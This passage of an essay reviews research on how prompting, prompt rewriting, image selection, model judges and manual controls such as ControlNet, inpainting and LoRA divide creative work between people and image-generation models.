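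For 62% of the last prompts, judges thought the words described the target better than they described the image the model had made from them. The participants who wrote these prompts had a definite picture in front of them and described it fairly well, but the model's image didn't match the description. The experiment predates the current chat-based generators, which follow instructions better, and it didn't allow people to correct part of an image.

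### When the model changes

People adapt to new versions of a model as well as to individual pictures. Midjourney released version 4 in November 2022, a little over three months after version 3. Lin ran 500 prompts on versions 1 to 6, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe the resulting images, and compared the descriptions with the prompts. Version 4's images matched the prompts much better than version 3's did.

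Users changed their wording as soon as the new version was released. Lin compared the last 50 prompts each person wrote before the release with the first 50 afterwards. People used "realistic" and "detailed" less, because the new version produced those qualities by default. They used more words for colours and photography, which it handled better, and wrote more often in ordinary sentences. The average prompt grew by 3.3 words from 19.6, and only 1.1 of the added words were ones like "a" and "the". McCormack and colleagues found that Midjourney prompts were shorter in late 2023 than in 2022, but their sample had twenty times as many users by then, many of them casual, whereas Lin followed the same regular users through the change.

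To separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new model, Lin took the final prompts of 1,000 sessions from each version and matched each old prompt with a similar new one. Then Lin ran the old prompts on the new model and the new prompts on the old model. This gave four images for each pair:

- $A$: old model, old prompt
- $M$: new model, old prompt
- $P$: old model, new prompt
- $B$: new model, new prompt

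GPT-4o described the images, and another model converted each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The change from $A$ to $B$ counts as 100%. The model's share is the part of that distance covered by changing the model alone:

$$\text{model share} = \frac{(M-A)\cdot(B-A)}{\lVert B-A\rVert^2}$$

The formula for the prompt's share has $P$ in place of $M$. On average, changing the prompt accounted for 73% of the shift and changing the model for 20%. The remaining 7% came from changing both together. Lin concludes that the model and human input are complements, because a better model makes human input more valuable.

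The 73% probably includes more than adaptation. The matched prompts came from different sessions, so the people who wrote them may have wanted different pictures. In one of Lin's examples, the old prompt is "supernova,8k" and the new one describes an ethereal celestial space and includes several terms for image quality. Replacing the supernova changes the image, but the choice to replace it may be unrelated to the upgrade.

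The evidence that the two are complements is also weaker than it looks. Lin relies mainly on both shares being positive, as they were for 96.5% of the pairs. But chance can make both shares positive, because both calculations start from the same image $A$. If the seed gave $A$ some unusual feature, other images, including $B$, are likely to lack it, so losing it counts as movement towards $B$ whether the prompt or the model has changed.

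### Whether better prompts make better pictures

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by giving people the same tasks and assigning the models at random. In two experiments, 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. Each person used OpenAI's DALL·E 2, the newer DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with a language model secretly rewriting their prompts, without knowing which version they had. They earned $4 for writing at least ten prompts in up to 25 minutes, plus an $8 bonus if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

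In the first experiment, in December 2023, participants had to copy one of 15 target images as closely as possible. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and had software measure how similar they were to the target. They then ran the DALL·E 2 users' prompts on DALL·E 3, which let them split the improvement in quality, $Q$, into two parts:

$$\Delta Q = \underbrace{Q(\text{new},p_{\text{old}})-Q(\text{old},p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(\text{new},p_{\text{new}})-Q(\text{new},p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better prompts}}$$

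"Old" and "new" refer to the two models, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the prompts people wrote while using them. DALL·E 3 users made images that were closer to the target by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The better model accounted for 51% of this gain and the better prompts for 48%. (The shares don't add up to 100% because the researchers estimated them separately.) DALL·E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, although nobody had told them the model could handle more detail.

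In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, participants designed logos from short briefs. One brief, for a family brewery in Vermont, required a pine tree, hops and barley and left everything else open. Logos have no correct answer, so a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared them in pairs nearly 21 million times. DALL·E 3's logos scored clearly higher. The difference implies that an average DALL·E 3 logo would beat an average DALL·E 2 logo about 69% of the time. Participants again wrote longer prompts for the newer model, by about the same proportion, but this time the prompts accounted for only 7.2% of the gain, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The model accounted for 92.7%.

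A language model is a questionable judge of logos. The researchers also had people judge about 19,000 pairs, but for some briefs the judges agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. This supports the idea that the task was open-ended, but it also makes the logo result less certain than the copying result.

Prompts account for 73% of the change in Lin's study and 7% here because Lin measured how far the images shifted, while Jahani and colleagues measured how much they improved. Replacing "cat" with "dog" in a prompt changes the image a lot without making it any better. Likewise, when Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL·E 3 users' prompts on DALL·E 2, the images were no closer to the target, within the margin of error, than those from the DALL·E 2 users' own prompts. The DALL·E 3 users' longer prompts helped only with a model that could follow them. By Lin's method, about 51%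 of the gain in the copying task would come from the model, 12% from the prompts and 37% from the two together.

Prompts therefore determine a lot about which picture appears, but they affect its quality mainly when somebody needs a particular picture. When many pictures would do, extra words mostly select a different good one. Paid illustration usually falls between these two cases. The editor of the crime novel had no target image, but once the designer had decided on one oar and space for the title, any picture without them was wrong. As such requirements increase, the job becomes more like copying a target, and careful revision becomes more useful.

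### When software rewrites the prompt

DALL·E 3 normally passes a request through a language model, which adds detail before the image is generated. In the experiments, this hidden rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage when people had to copy a target image, apparently because the added details weren't in the target. For logos, quality rose by 3.2% with rewriting, a difference indistinguishable from chance. Rewriting can help only if the user would accept the additions, and it most harms people who know exactly what they want.

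*PRISM* (2026) trains a prompt rewriter on good prompts from a community of users. It shortens the prompts to between a quarter and half of their length, or deletes most of the phrases about style and quality, and the rewriter learns to restore what is missing. When a user types a few words, the rewriter adds the sort of detail that other people have liked, so part of the vision comes from their taste.

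*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes a free image model, illustrates rewriting with a request for a "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster", which leaves out the layout, style, colour, content and lettering. The model's rewriter fills these in. It also deliberately cleans up unsafe requests, even though the result may be further from what the user typed. The paper finds that different image models need different rewriters and recommends developing each model and its rewriter together. If companies do this for each new version, they take over some of the work that Midjourney's users did themselves in 2022.

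Software can also revise the prompt between images. *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) has a model compare each image with the request, identify errors such as a stray miniature umbrella, and write a more explicit prompt for the next attempt. This corrects mismatches with the request, but it can't detect preferences the user never stated. A system has to ask about those, and *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes one that shows people visual options and builds the prompt from their answers. In one session, the prompt grew to 160 words, eight times its original length, after six rounds of generation. The user wrote little of it but, by choosing among the options, made more of the decisions than they would have with a hidden rewriter.

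### Prompting as a skill

In May and June 2022, before most people had heard of image generators, Oppenlaender and colleagues tested whether untrained people could write prompts. Of their 227 participants, 52 rated prompts and images, and could tell good prompts from bad ones fairly well. Another 125 wrote three prompts each for a digital artwork. They described scenes vividly but rarely mentioned a style, and only one person deliberately used a keyword from the hobbyists' vocabulary. Fifty of them then saw their images and revised their prompts once. A third of the new sets of images were better, about half were no different, and 15% were worse.

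The researchers concluded that prompting is a skill people have to learn, though a single revision gave the participants little chance to learn it. Much of what they lacked was vocabulary such as "unreal engine", which soon mattered less. McCormack and colleagues say early versions of Stable Diffusion needed such terms to produce good images, but the versions available by late 2023 did not. Oppenlaender and colleagues themselves call prompting "a perishable skill with a short shelf life" and note that David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, advised people not to put much effort into it.

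They imagined four possible futures for prompting: a specialist's skill, an everyday skill, an obsolete skill, or a form of personal style and curation. The first looks the least likely for ordinary pictures. Jahani and colleagues' participants came from the general public and adapted to a better model within ten prompts, without any training. The better model also helped weak performers most, with an estimated gain in the copying task about twice as large at the bottom of the range of results as at the top. It is hard to charge for a skill that most people pick up in half an hour and that matters less to the result as models improve. Prompting may not be only a human skill either, since *AtelierEval* (2026) is a benchmark for testing both people and language models as prompters.

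Simple wording works as long as the model's defaults suit the purpose. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) examined generated pictures as training material for image-recognition programs, which have to learn from varied pictures, not just attractive ones. It found that newer models need very detailed prompts to be useful for this. A client who wants something unusual also needs a more detailed prompt.

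Skill in describing pictures may well stay useful longer than prompting tricks. Canossa, Toender and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Hand*, gave 25 design and computing students half an hour with Midjourney to create a Brutalist medieval castle, a task that a commercial studio uses to recruit designers. Students with more visual training used a larger vocabulary, varied their prompts more and referred more often to styles and movements in art. Those who knew more about AI tended to stick to the exact wording of the brief. In the group's earlier analysis, neither visual training, knowledge of AI nor prompting experience made the images more attractive in general, but the visually trained students' images fulfilled the brief better. With 25 students, this is only suggestive. The visually trained students also expected more control than Midjourney gave them, and were less satisfied with the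 process.

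## Selecting among images, and what artistic training adds

Someone has to choose among the pictures that a prompt produces. This selection accounted for only a few bits in the count of choices, yet it gave the crime cover its channel of water. Extra candidates now take very little time to make. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a model, released on 4 November, whose faster version can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. A designer could have a hundred drafts in ten minutes, but finding the best one would be harder than making them.

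### What a good eye is worth

Suppose the quality of the images from one prompt follows the bell curve, with an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which measures how widely they vary. Someone who takes the first image gets $\mu$ on average. Someone who looks at $n$ images and always recognises the best gets $\mu + \sigma m_n$, where

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

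Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of $x$. The integral weights each value the winner could have by the chance that one image has that value while the other $n-1$ fall below it.

Real judges make mistakes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the chooser's impressions and true quality, so that 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means guessing. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, the impression an image makes is

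$$s = r\,q + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is an error unrelated to it. An image that makes an impression of $s$ has an expected quality of only $rs$, because the rest of the impression is error. The most impressive of $n$ images scores $m_n$ on average for impression, and therefore $r m_n$ for quality:

$$\text{expected quality} = \mu + r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

| Images seen | Gain with perfect judgement ($r=1$) | Gain with fair judgement ($r=0.5$) |
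|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

A perfect judge choosing from 10 images gains 1.54 standard deviations over the average image, while a fair judge choosing from 100 gains only 1.25. The fair judge would need more than 500 images to match the perfect judge. The fair judge will also be overconfident, because the image they pick from 100 looks 2.51 standard deviations better than average but is only half that much better.

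Returns fall quickly as the batch grows. At Bennett Miller's rate of one image in 5,000, a perfect judge would gain about 3.7 standard deviations, only 1.2 more than from picking the best of a hundred. Adding a second judge can help more than adding images. If two fair judges make unrelated mistakes and average their impressions, their joint $r$ is about 0.63. With a batch of 10, they would do about as well as one fair judge choosing from 24.

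These figures assume that the images are independent draws from the same bell curve and that the chooser judges the last as accurately as the first. Neither assumption is quite true, because people get tired and images from one prompt tend to share their faults. If the model draws two oars every time, the designer could look at a thousand boats without finding the one she wants. The calculation also treats quality as a single number, but the designer and the editor may want different things, so a chooser can have a high $r$ by her own standard and a low one by her client's.

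Artistic training could help in two places, by improving the prompt, which raises $\mu$, or by improving the eye, which raises $r$.

### Evidence from an art-sharing site

Early field evidence on both comes from Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*. They analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site, including 5,800 known to have started using image models. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes among artists who had taken up AI with changes over the same period among artists who had not, or had not yet.

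Adopters' output rose by 25% over time, though the increase was larger at first. The average adopter posted about 7 extra works in the first month and 15 in the second. Their pictures also became more popular, with the share of views that led to a favourite, the site's equivalent of a like, rising from 2% before adoption to 3% by the sixth month.

To measure novelty, the researchers had software describe each picture in words and compared the description with those of earlier works. Adopters' subjects became less novel on average, although their most novel subjects became slightly more so. Their visual style became less novel by both measures. Artists whose subjects grew more original after adoption tended to gain the most favourites per view, even if their earlier work had been conventional. Zhou and Lee conclude that having ideas and filtering the results for coherence are likely to become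 more important than mechanical skill.

The researchers call the filtering part of this conclusion "speculative", because the site shows only what people posted and they never saw a rejected image. Six months of rising popularity could equally come from artists getting better at choosing images, from practice with prompts, or from the better models that appeared during those months. The link between original subjects and favourites is only a correlation. The artists also chose whether to adopt AI. The researchers tested whether a burst of inspiration explained both the adoption and the output, but no such test is conclusive. Favourites are also free to give, so they are weak evidence of what a client would pay for.

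*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up, clarifies the role of volume. The researchers followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023. They represented each work's subject as a point in a space of ideas and drew the tightest boundary around all the points. The works at the corners of this boundary are the furthest from everything else. After Midjourney's release, AI users had on average 2.2% more of these corner works than similar artists who did not use AI. When the researchers reduced the AI users' output to the same number of works as the other artists', the AI users had 2.1% fewer corner works.

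On this measure, AI users found more new ideas only because they made more pictures. Each picture was less likely to contain one. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of a further benefit from combining a person with a model. They did find that new ideas came from more people. The most productive tenth of AI users accounted for nearly 35% of the corner works before image models arrived and about 23% by late 2023. The measure does not assess whether a new idea was any good, and the site caters to hobbyists.

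### Fifty artists, forty-nine laypeople and GPT-4o

An experiment can separate the effect of writing the prompt from the effect of choosing among the images. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional visual artists, who averaged 22 years in the field, with 49 laypeople who had similar levels of education and the same mix of native and non-native English speakers. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

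Every participant did two tasks, with four reference images in each. In the copying task, they wrote a prompt to produce a picture as close as possible to the reference. In the creative task, the picture had to be as different as possible from the reference in content and appearance, but the researchers had fixed the opening words of the prompt. Someone whose prompt had to begin with "a photo of a grey Mini Cooper", for example, needed to disguise the car, transform it or bury it in something else. Participants had two minutes to write each prompt, with a limit of 30 words. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo then made four images from four fixed seeds, and the participant had 30 seconds to choose the most suitable.

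The researchers measured similarity with CLIP, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives similar pictures similar lists. A score of 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers averaged the scores of all four images to judge the prompts separately from the choices.

The artists did better at both tasks. In copying, the artists' baseline score was about 0.90, and the laypeople's images scored 0.03 lower. In the creative task, where lower scores are better, the baseline was 0.82, and the laypeople's images scored 0.02 higher. These differences are small, and whether an artist or a layperson wrote the prompt explains only about 3% of the variation in copying and 1% in the creative task. The artists had used AI more, but the researchers controlled for this, and experience with AI had no reliable effect of its own. The artists named a style more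 often and wrote longer prompts, and both habits correlated with better scores.

The images people picked showed roughly the same gaps between the groups as the full sets did. When the researchers ranked each chosen image within its set of four, artists chose no better than laypeople ($p = 0.71$). But the four images in a set were nearly alike, with an average similarity of 0.93 in copying and 0.91 in the creative task, so even an expert had little basis for choosing, and the best choice was hardly better than the worst. The experiment shows that the artists' advantage came from their prompts, but it does not settle whether they would choose better from a more varied set.

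The researchers then gave the tasks to GPT-4o, with much the same instructions and the same word limit. It wrote ten prompts for each reference image but didn't choose among the results. In the copying task, its images were about as close to the reference as the artists' and 0.04 closer than the laypeople's. In the creative task, they were 0.05 further from the reference than the artists' and 0.07 further than the laypeople's. People still produced the best single result in each task, and GPT-4o's creative images were more like one another than the artists' were.

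A general-purpose model from 2024 matched or beat the average of fifty professionals at writing prompts. The creative result deserves less weight because the score measures only how different a picture is, so an ugly or pointless picture could do very well. Random words did score worse than real participants on average, so the score rewards something more than noise. Nobody could revise a prompt after seeing the results, and revision produces much of the improvement when the target is fixed. The researchers had also already decided what would make a picture right, which is part of an artist's work.

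### Where the idea comes from

The order was different in a test that left more room for ideas. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) showed 27 artists and 26 non-artists a series of abstract shapes. Participants listed what each shape made them imagine, and had two minutes to draw one of those things around it. The researchers also adapted a version of Stable Diffusion XL to the style of these drawings and had it complete the same shapes. Half the time its prompt included one of the participants' ideas, such as "whale" or "camping tent". Otherwise the prompt asked for a monochrome children's drawing without naming a subject.

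Without knowing where the drawings came from, 255 people rated 1,000 of them, and the artists' drawings scored highest for creativity. Non-artists scored 0.42 lower than the artists, the model with a human idea 0.51 lower, and the model without one 0.97 lower. A human idea of just a word or two closed nearly half the gap between the model and the artists, and brought the model's score within the margin of error of the non-artists' score.

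Rondini and colleagues conclude that image models are not autonomous creative agents, but their experiment shows only that drawings benefit from having a subject. It didn't test whether a person has to supply that subject. The image model that was given no idea had no language model attached that could have produced one from the shape, such as a whale, and GPT-4o's performance in Eisenmann and colleagues' study suggests that a language model could have done this.

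GPT-4o took part as a judge, rating every drawing 30 times on the same scales as the human raters. It gave higher marks than they did overall. Like them, it ranked the drawings without an idea last, but it barely distinguished the artists' drawings from the non-artists' or from the model's better ones. Someone who used it to choose from a mix of these drawings would lose much of what the artists contributed. If human taste is the standard, GPT-4o's $r$ was low for pictures of this kind.

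### When nobody is in charge

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied what a system produces when no person gives it ideas or chooses among the results. They connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, then LLaVA, a model that can read images, described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The researchers ran each of 100 very different starting prompts for 100 rounds at each of seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

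One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The picture changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with similar scenes, and software that sorted the 700 final descriptions by meaning found 12 groups, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. More randomness made the pictures change more from one round to the next but did not lead to new kinds of scenes. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". They also tried 16 pairs of models, combining four image generators with four describers, and the images again formed clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describer explained about 14% of the variation in how fast the content drifted, and the choice of image generator explained almost none.

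This is good evidence that models have strong defaults, but it is little evidence about machine judgement. No step in the loop involved judging, although Hintze and colleagues write of AI systems judging their own creative output. Each round produced one picture and passed it on regardless of quality, and neither model received the original prompt again. The image generator has to fill in whatever the 50 words leave out, and it tends to use what was common in its training pictures. After a hundred rounds, only its additions are left. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett found that people also drift towards the familiar when they redraw pictures and retell stories from memory in a chain.

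Three Cambridge researchers, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath, dispute that comparison in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation* (2026). They blame training data in which Western and commercial pictures are heavily over-represented, and they doubt that putting a person in charge solves the problem. They had tried to use DALL·E 3 to recreate paintings by S. M. Sultan, who painted rural life in Bangladesh. They knew exactly which picture they wanted, wrote long and detailed prompts, tried prompts in the local language and took advice from ChatGPT, but still got distorted versions of everyday things such as the lungi, a wrapped garment. When the training data include too little of a subject, a person's vision and selection can't make up for it, because the batch doesn't contain the right image.

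A test of machine taste has to let the machine choose among images. Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let visitors breed pictures. A visitor chose favourites from a set of small abstract images, the program made mutated copies, and after many rounds the visitor published the result for others to continue. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the visitors. At each step the model saw 15 images and picked the parents of the next set. Its only goal was to follow its own preferences.

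The model kept returning to the same subjects, and its collections contained dozens of trivial variations on a single fox or fishbone. By one measure, its range of subjects was barely wider than random choice would have produced (0.696 against 0.692), while human visitors scored 0.730. The model also moved between more closely related subjects. Human visitors got to a picture of a car from a face, by way of an eye and a frog, while the model got there from a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did worse than 2.5 Pro and concentrated even more on refining a few forms.

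Part of the human advantage came from the number of people involved. When Earle and colleagues gave the model 1,000 different personalities to draw on, its range of subjects reached 0.734, slightly above the human figure, and its visual range came close to the human one. But 10 to 20% of the resulting pictures were noisy grey patterns that no person could interpret. The researchers suspect that these images exploit quirks in how the models process images, so that many personalities could each find what they were looking for in them. This is an extreme case of the fair judge's overconfidence, because heavy selection by a flawed judge favours images that the judge overrates.

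### Models as art directors

Most systems that people use start with a request, which a model can check its pictures against, as with the stray umbrella. Several systems published in 2026 give models more of the work. In *GenAgent* (2026), one model does everything except the drawing, from working out what the user intends to deciding when the picture is good enough. *Generation Navigator* (2026) uses a critic to mark each picture for beauty and completeness, and a second model to decide from the critic's diagnosis whether to continue. *RS-Gen* (2026) adds web searches for facts. Commercial products besides ChatGPT Images 2.0 also plan their pictures. The design company Canva launched its first in-house image model in October, and gen-ai.news' *Canva’s first AI image model plans designs before generating them* (2026) reports that the model draws up a layout before the picture.

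The most informative test of such a system comes from Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImageRSI*, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba. Their system works in this order:

1. A language model breaks the request into a fixed list of requirements, including some the user left unstated. A labelled diagram of a solar eclipse, for instance, needs the Moon between the Sun and the Earth.
2. The system looks up facts and searches a library of tricks that worked on earlier requests. A trick enters the library only after tests with and without it, on the same seed, show that it helps.
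3. The image model makes one picture.
4. A judge model scores the picture for following instructions, factual accuracy, technical quality, beauty and physical plausibility, and describes any defects.
5. If the score is high enough and no serious fault turns up, the system delivers the picture. Otherwise it rewrites the prompt to fix the defects and tries again, up to twice.

The test used 431 difficult requests, each with a checklist, and a picture passed only if it satisfied every item. On its own, Alibaba's image model Wan2.7 passed 38.3%. With the planning and the library, the first picture passed 53.4% of the time, before any correction. The researchers then compared ways of using a second attempt when the judge had rejected the first:

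| Second attempt | Requests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Same prompt again, judge keeps the better picture | 55.0% |
| Rewrite the prompt without being told what was wrong | 56.6% |
| Rewrite to fix the named defects | 57.8% |
| Rewrite to fix the named defects, with the original requirements locked | 65.7% |

Selecting among images added 1.6 percentage points, and specific criticism added 12.3. One request was for a desert petrol station with the full Shell emblem, including the name, in two places. The first picture showed the scallop shell without the name, and another try with the same prompt didn't fix that. Because the images shared the same fault, choosing between them was nearly useless, but naming the fault worked. Locking the requirements also helped, because it stopped a correction to one thing from spoiling another.

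A large part of an art director's job is telling the illustrator what is wrong and what must stay the same. Here a model did this well enough to raise the success rate by nearly a quarter, though a third of the requests still failed. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked the checklists, which covered details such as whether the emblem has its lettering but not whether the picture is worth looking at. Two attempts also leave little to choose from. For an open request, where many different pictures would pass, a larger batch and good visual judgment should matter more than they did here.

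### A preserve or a habit

In November the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to make a poster for the programme to save the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes how he told the model to research the subject, give the poster a 1970s design and make it "look really cool". The model draws by writing code that specifies each shape, so it's easy to change one part and leave the rest alone. It drew a plump green bird in front of orange and yellow rings on a night sky, and chose which statistics to print, including the record of 325 living birds. Willison asked for a more realistic face and sent pictures of places where the lettering didn't fit. He had to point out the lettering problems partly because the software he was using didn't let the model see its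 own drawing.

Most of the vision in this poster came from the model, which worked out the composition and nearly all the details. Willison contributed a subject, a period style and a few objections, roughly what Fra Bernardo gave Ghirlandaio. This case is not unusual, since models can now write prompts as well as the average professional artist did in a short test, and can find and correct many of their own mistakes. When the brief is clear, people supply their own vision because they enjoy it or are used to doing so, and a client who is content with a good poster can leave most of it out.

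The case that only people can choose well among images is stronger when nobody has written down what would make the picture right. In such cases, the models in these experiments kept preferring the same few things, and their taste matched people's poorly. But the models that judged badly were GPT-4o and two generations of Gemini older than the one Willison used, and giving a model many personalities closed most of the measurable gap in variety. People seem to be better at this for now, but it doesn't look like something only they could ever do. As long as people are the clients, they decide what a picture is for. A model can propose many reasons for a poster about parrots, but at least one has to matter to the people running the conservation programme.

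The crime cover would have been a mixed case for a system like the one Han and colleagues built. The system would list the missing oar among its requirements, and would probably catch the second oar sooner than a tired designer. No checklist would include the channel of water, because nobody asked for it. A critic given the title's position might well have scored that picture highly, but the system stops at the first picture that passes, while the designer kept looking through a set of forty.

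## Manual refinement and direct control

The cover's designer chose the picture with the channel of water, but she still had to remove a second oar. If she had prompted again, she could have lost the channel. Artists have other methods that let them control one aspect of a picture and leave the rest alone. These methods differ in what the person sets and what the model generates.

### Sketches, control images and masks

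Image-to-image generation starts from an existing picture, often a sketch, instead of from pure noise. The program adds some noise to the sketch, and the model removes it under the influence of the prompt. A strength setting between 0 and 1 determines how much noise the program adds. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the sketch and the noise start with these weights:

| Strength | Weight of the sketch | Weight of the noise |
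|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

A sketch with a weight of 0.28 still strongly influences the image, because the noise varies at random from pixel to pixel and mostly cancels out over a large area. Averaged over a patch 100 pixels square, the noise shrinks to a hundredth of its size, about 0.01, while the patch's average colour keeps its weight of 0.28. Small details cover too few pixels for the noise to cancel out, so they are lost first. The person therefore determines the placement of large shapes and colours, and the model generates edges, textures and details. At 0.8, even the large shapes have only a faint influence.

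Image-to-image works badly with a pencil drawing, because the model treats the white paper as part of the picture's colour. A control image avoids this by supplying only geometry. It can be a line drawing, a stick figure that marks the joints of a body, or a depth map, in which shades of grey show how far away things are. *Design and Evaluation of a Stylistically Personalized Private Generative AI Workflow* (Hučko, 2026) describes the best-known method, ControlNet, which attaches extra trainable pathways to an existing diffusion model. The noise estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c,g)$, where $g$ is the control image.

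A line drawing fixes the outlines. A stick figure fixes the pose but not the person's build, face or clothes. A depth map fixes the size and distance of objects, though the model could still turn a boulder into a sofa of the same size. The model determines colour, light and surfaces unless the prompt mentions them.

Inpainting regenerates only a masked part of an image. Smith and colleagues explain that the program keeps adding noise to the area outside the mask, so that the new pixels can blend with it. One common version combines two pictures at every step:

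$$x_{t-1} = m\,x^{\text{new}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\,x^{\text{old}}_{t-1}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the area to be replaced and 0 outside it, $x^{\text{new}}$ is what the model generates, and $x^{\text{old}}$ is the original picture with noise added to match the current step. The person keeps everything outside the mask as it was, so the model determines only what goes inside, and the prompt can describe that area alone. Image models have trouble with prompts that say what to leave out, and masking avoids this because the designer can mask the oar and ask for mud.

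### Style adapters, references and paint

A style adapter changes the model itself. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the model's own numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the tables of numbers in the network, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + a\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables and $a$ sets the strength of the style. A table 4,096 numbers square holds about 16.8 million numbers. If the narrow tables are 16 numbers wide, the artist trains only 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

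Hučko trained adapters on 15 to 50 of each artist's images. The captions described what each image showed but not its style, except for an invented trigger word and a short label, which the adapter would learn to associate with the style. One illustrator recognised their own way of drawing the white of the eye socket, although the prompt had not asked for it. The adapter sets rendering habits like this one but leaves the subject and composition open.

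The same trial shows how easily people can pick a method that preserves the wrong features of an image. The illustrator put in a sketch, hoping the program would add to it, but got a new picture. A 3D artist wanted to restyle a robot without changing its shape, but got a different robot. Both used reference images, which pass on general visual features instead of exact outlines. A control image would probably have worked better, but Hučko had left out strong structural controls to keep the system fast and simple. Only these two artists took part in the first round, and one of them knew Hučko personally.

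Reference images are more useful for specifying what a character or an object looks like than for controlling the pose, setting and light, which the prompt and the model determine. Qwen (2025), an AI team at Alibaba, feeds the source picture into its editing model through two networks, one for meaning and one for appearance. According to gen-ai.news' *Edit Model for V8* (2026), Midjourney began testing a model in August that accepts up to four references and does inpainting.

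The last two methods don't need a model. In compositing, the artist cuts pieces out of several pictures and arranges them in layers. This sets their position, size and overlap, but the light rarely comes from the same direction in every piece. The artist has to correct the lighting by hand or run image-to-image over the whole picture at low strength. In overpainting, the artist paints on top of the generated image, which determines everything in the painted areas and leaves the rest as the model generated it.

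### From a rough sketch to a finished page

Suppose the publisher of the crime novel also wants a full-page illustration of the harbourmaster on the slipway, holding the missing oar. The designer could make it like this:

1. She sketches for ten minutes. The man stands on the left with the oar upright beside him, taller than he is, and the roofs of the village climb to the right. His hands look like mittens.
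2. She scans the sketch, darkens the lines and uses it as a control image, with a prompt for a harbourmaster in the 1950s, low sun and muted gouache. She applies the control for only the first 60% of the steps. The layout settles early, so the man stays where she drew him, and the model can straighten her wobbly lines later. She generates eight images and keeps one in which the sun is behind him and his shadow falls towards the reader.
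3. His fingers pass through the oar. She masks the hand and a short piece of the shaft, and asks for a weathered hand gripping a wooden pole. A strength of 0.6 keeps the new hand roughly where the old one was. The fifth attempt is good.
4. One of the roofs has a satellite dish, decades too early. She masks it and asks for a slate roof with a chimney, this time at full strength, because nothing of the dish should survive.
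5. In a painting program, she repaints the eyes so that he looks at the water instead of the reader. She adds the burn mark by which the detective will recognise the oar, and brushes some texture over the repaired patches to match the rest.

She came up with the idea, the arrangement, the gaze and the burn mark, and the model determined the coat, the stones and the sky. The model also put the sun behind the man, and she kept it there because she liked the shadow.

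### How artists work with these tools

Early users had few of these methods. For *Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists’ Creative Works*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 visual artists who had never used an image model and let them try OpenAI's DALL·E. Twelve saw it as a new way to find reference pictures, and 20 as a quick way to show an idea to a client, manager or colleague. Ten thought it inefficient for someone who already had a particular picture in mind. A fashion designer said it would take too long to describe a pair of trousers in sentences, with no guarantee that the result would match. The researchers recommended tools that accept rough drawings and models customised with an artist's portfolio, both of which are now available to artists.

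Some people still work with words alone. *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* examines how artists get round a model's stereotypes. De Groote and Riccio asked ten artists to depict something they expected Stable Diffusion 3 to misrepresent or censor. Each artist could make at most ten images, and the program generated each one from scratch, so nobody could repair an earlier picture.

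One artist wanted a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono but kept getting anime. Replacing "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" fixed the style, although the girl now looked Chinese or Vietnamese to the artist. Another artist asked for a gay man and got muscular, half-naked figures. Adding "fully clothed" didn't help, and the artist got a properly dressed man only by setting the scene in the mountains in winter.

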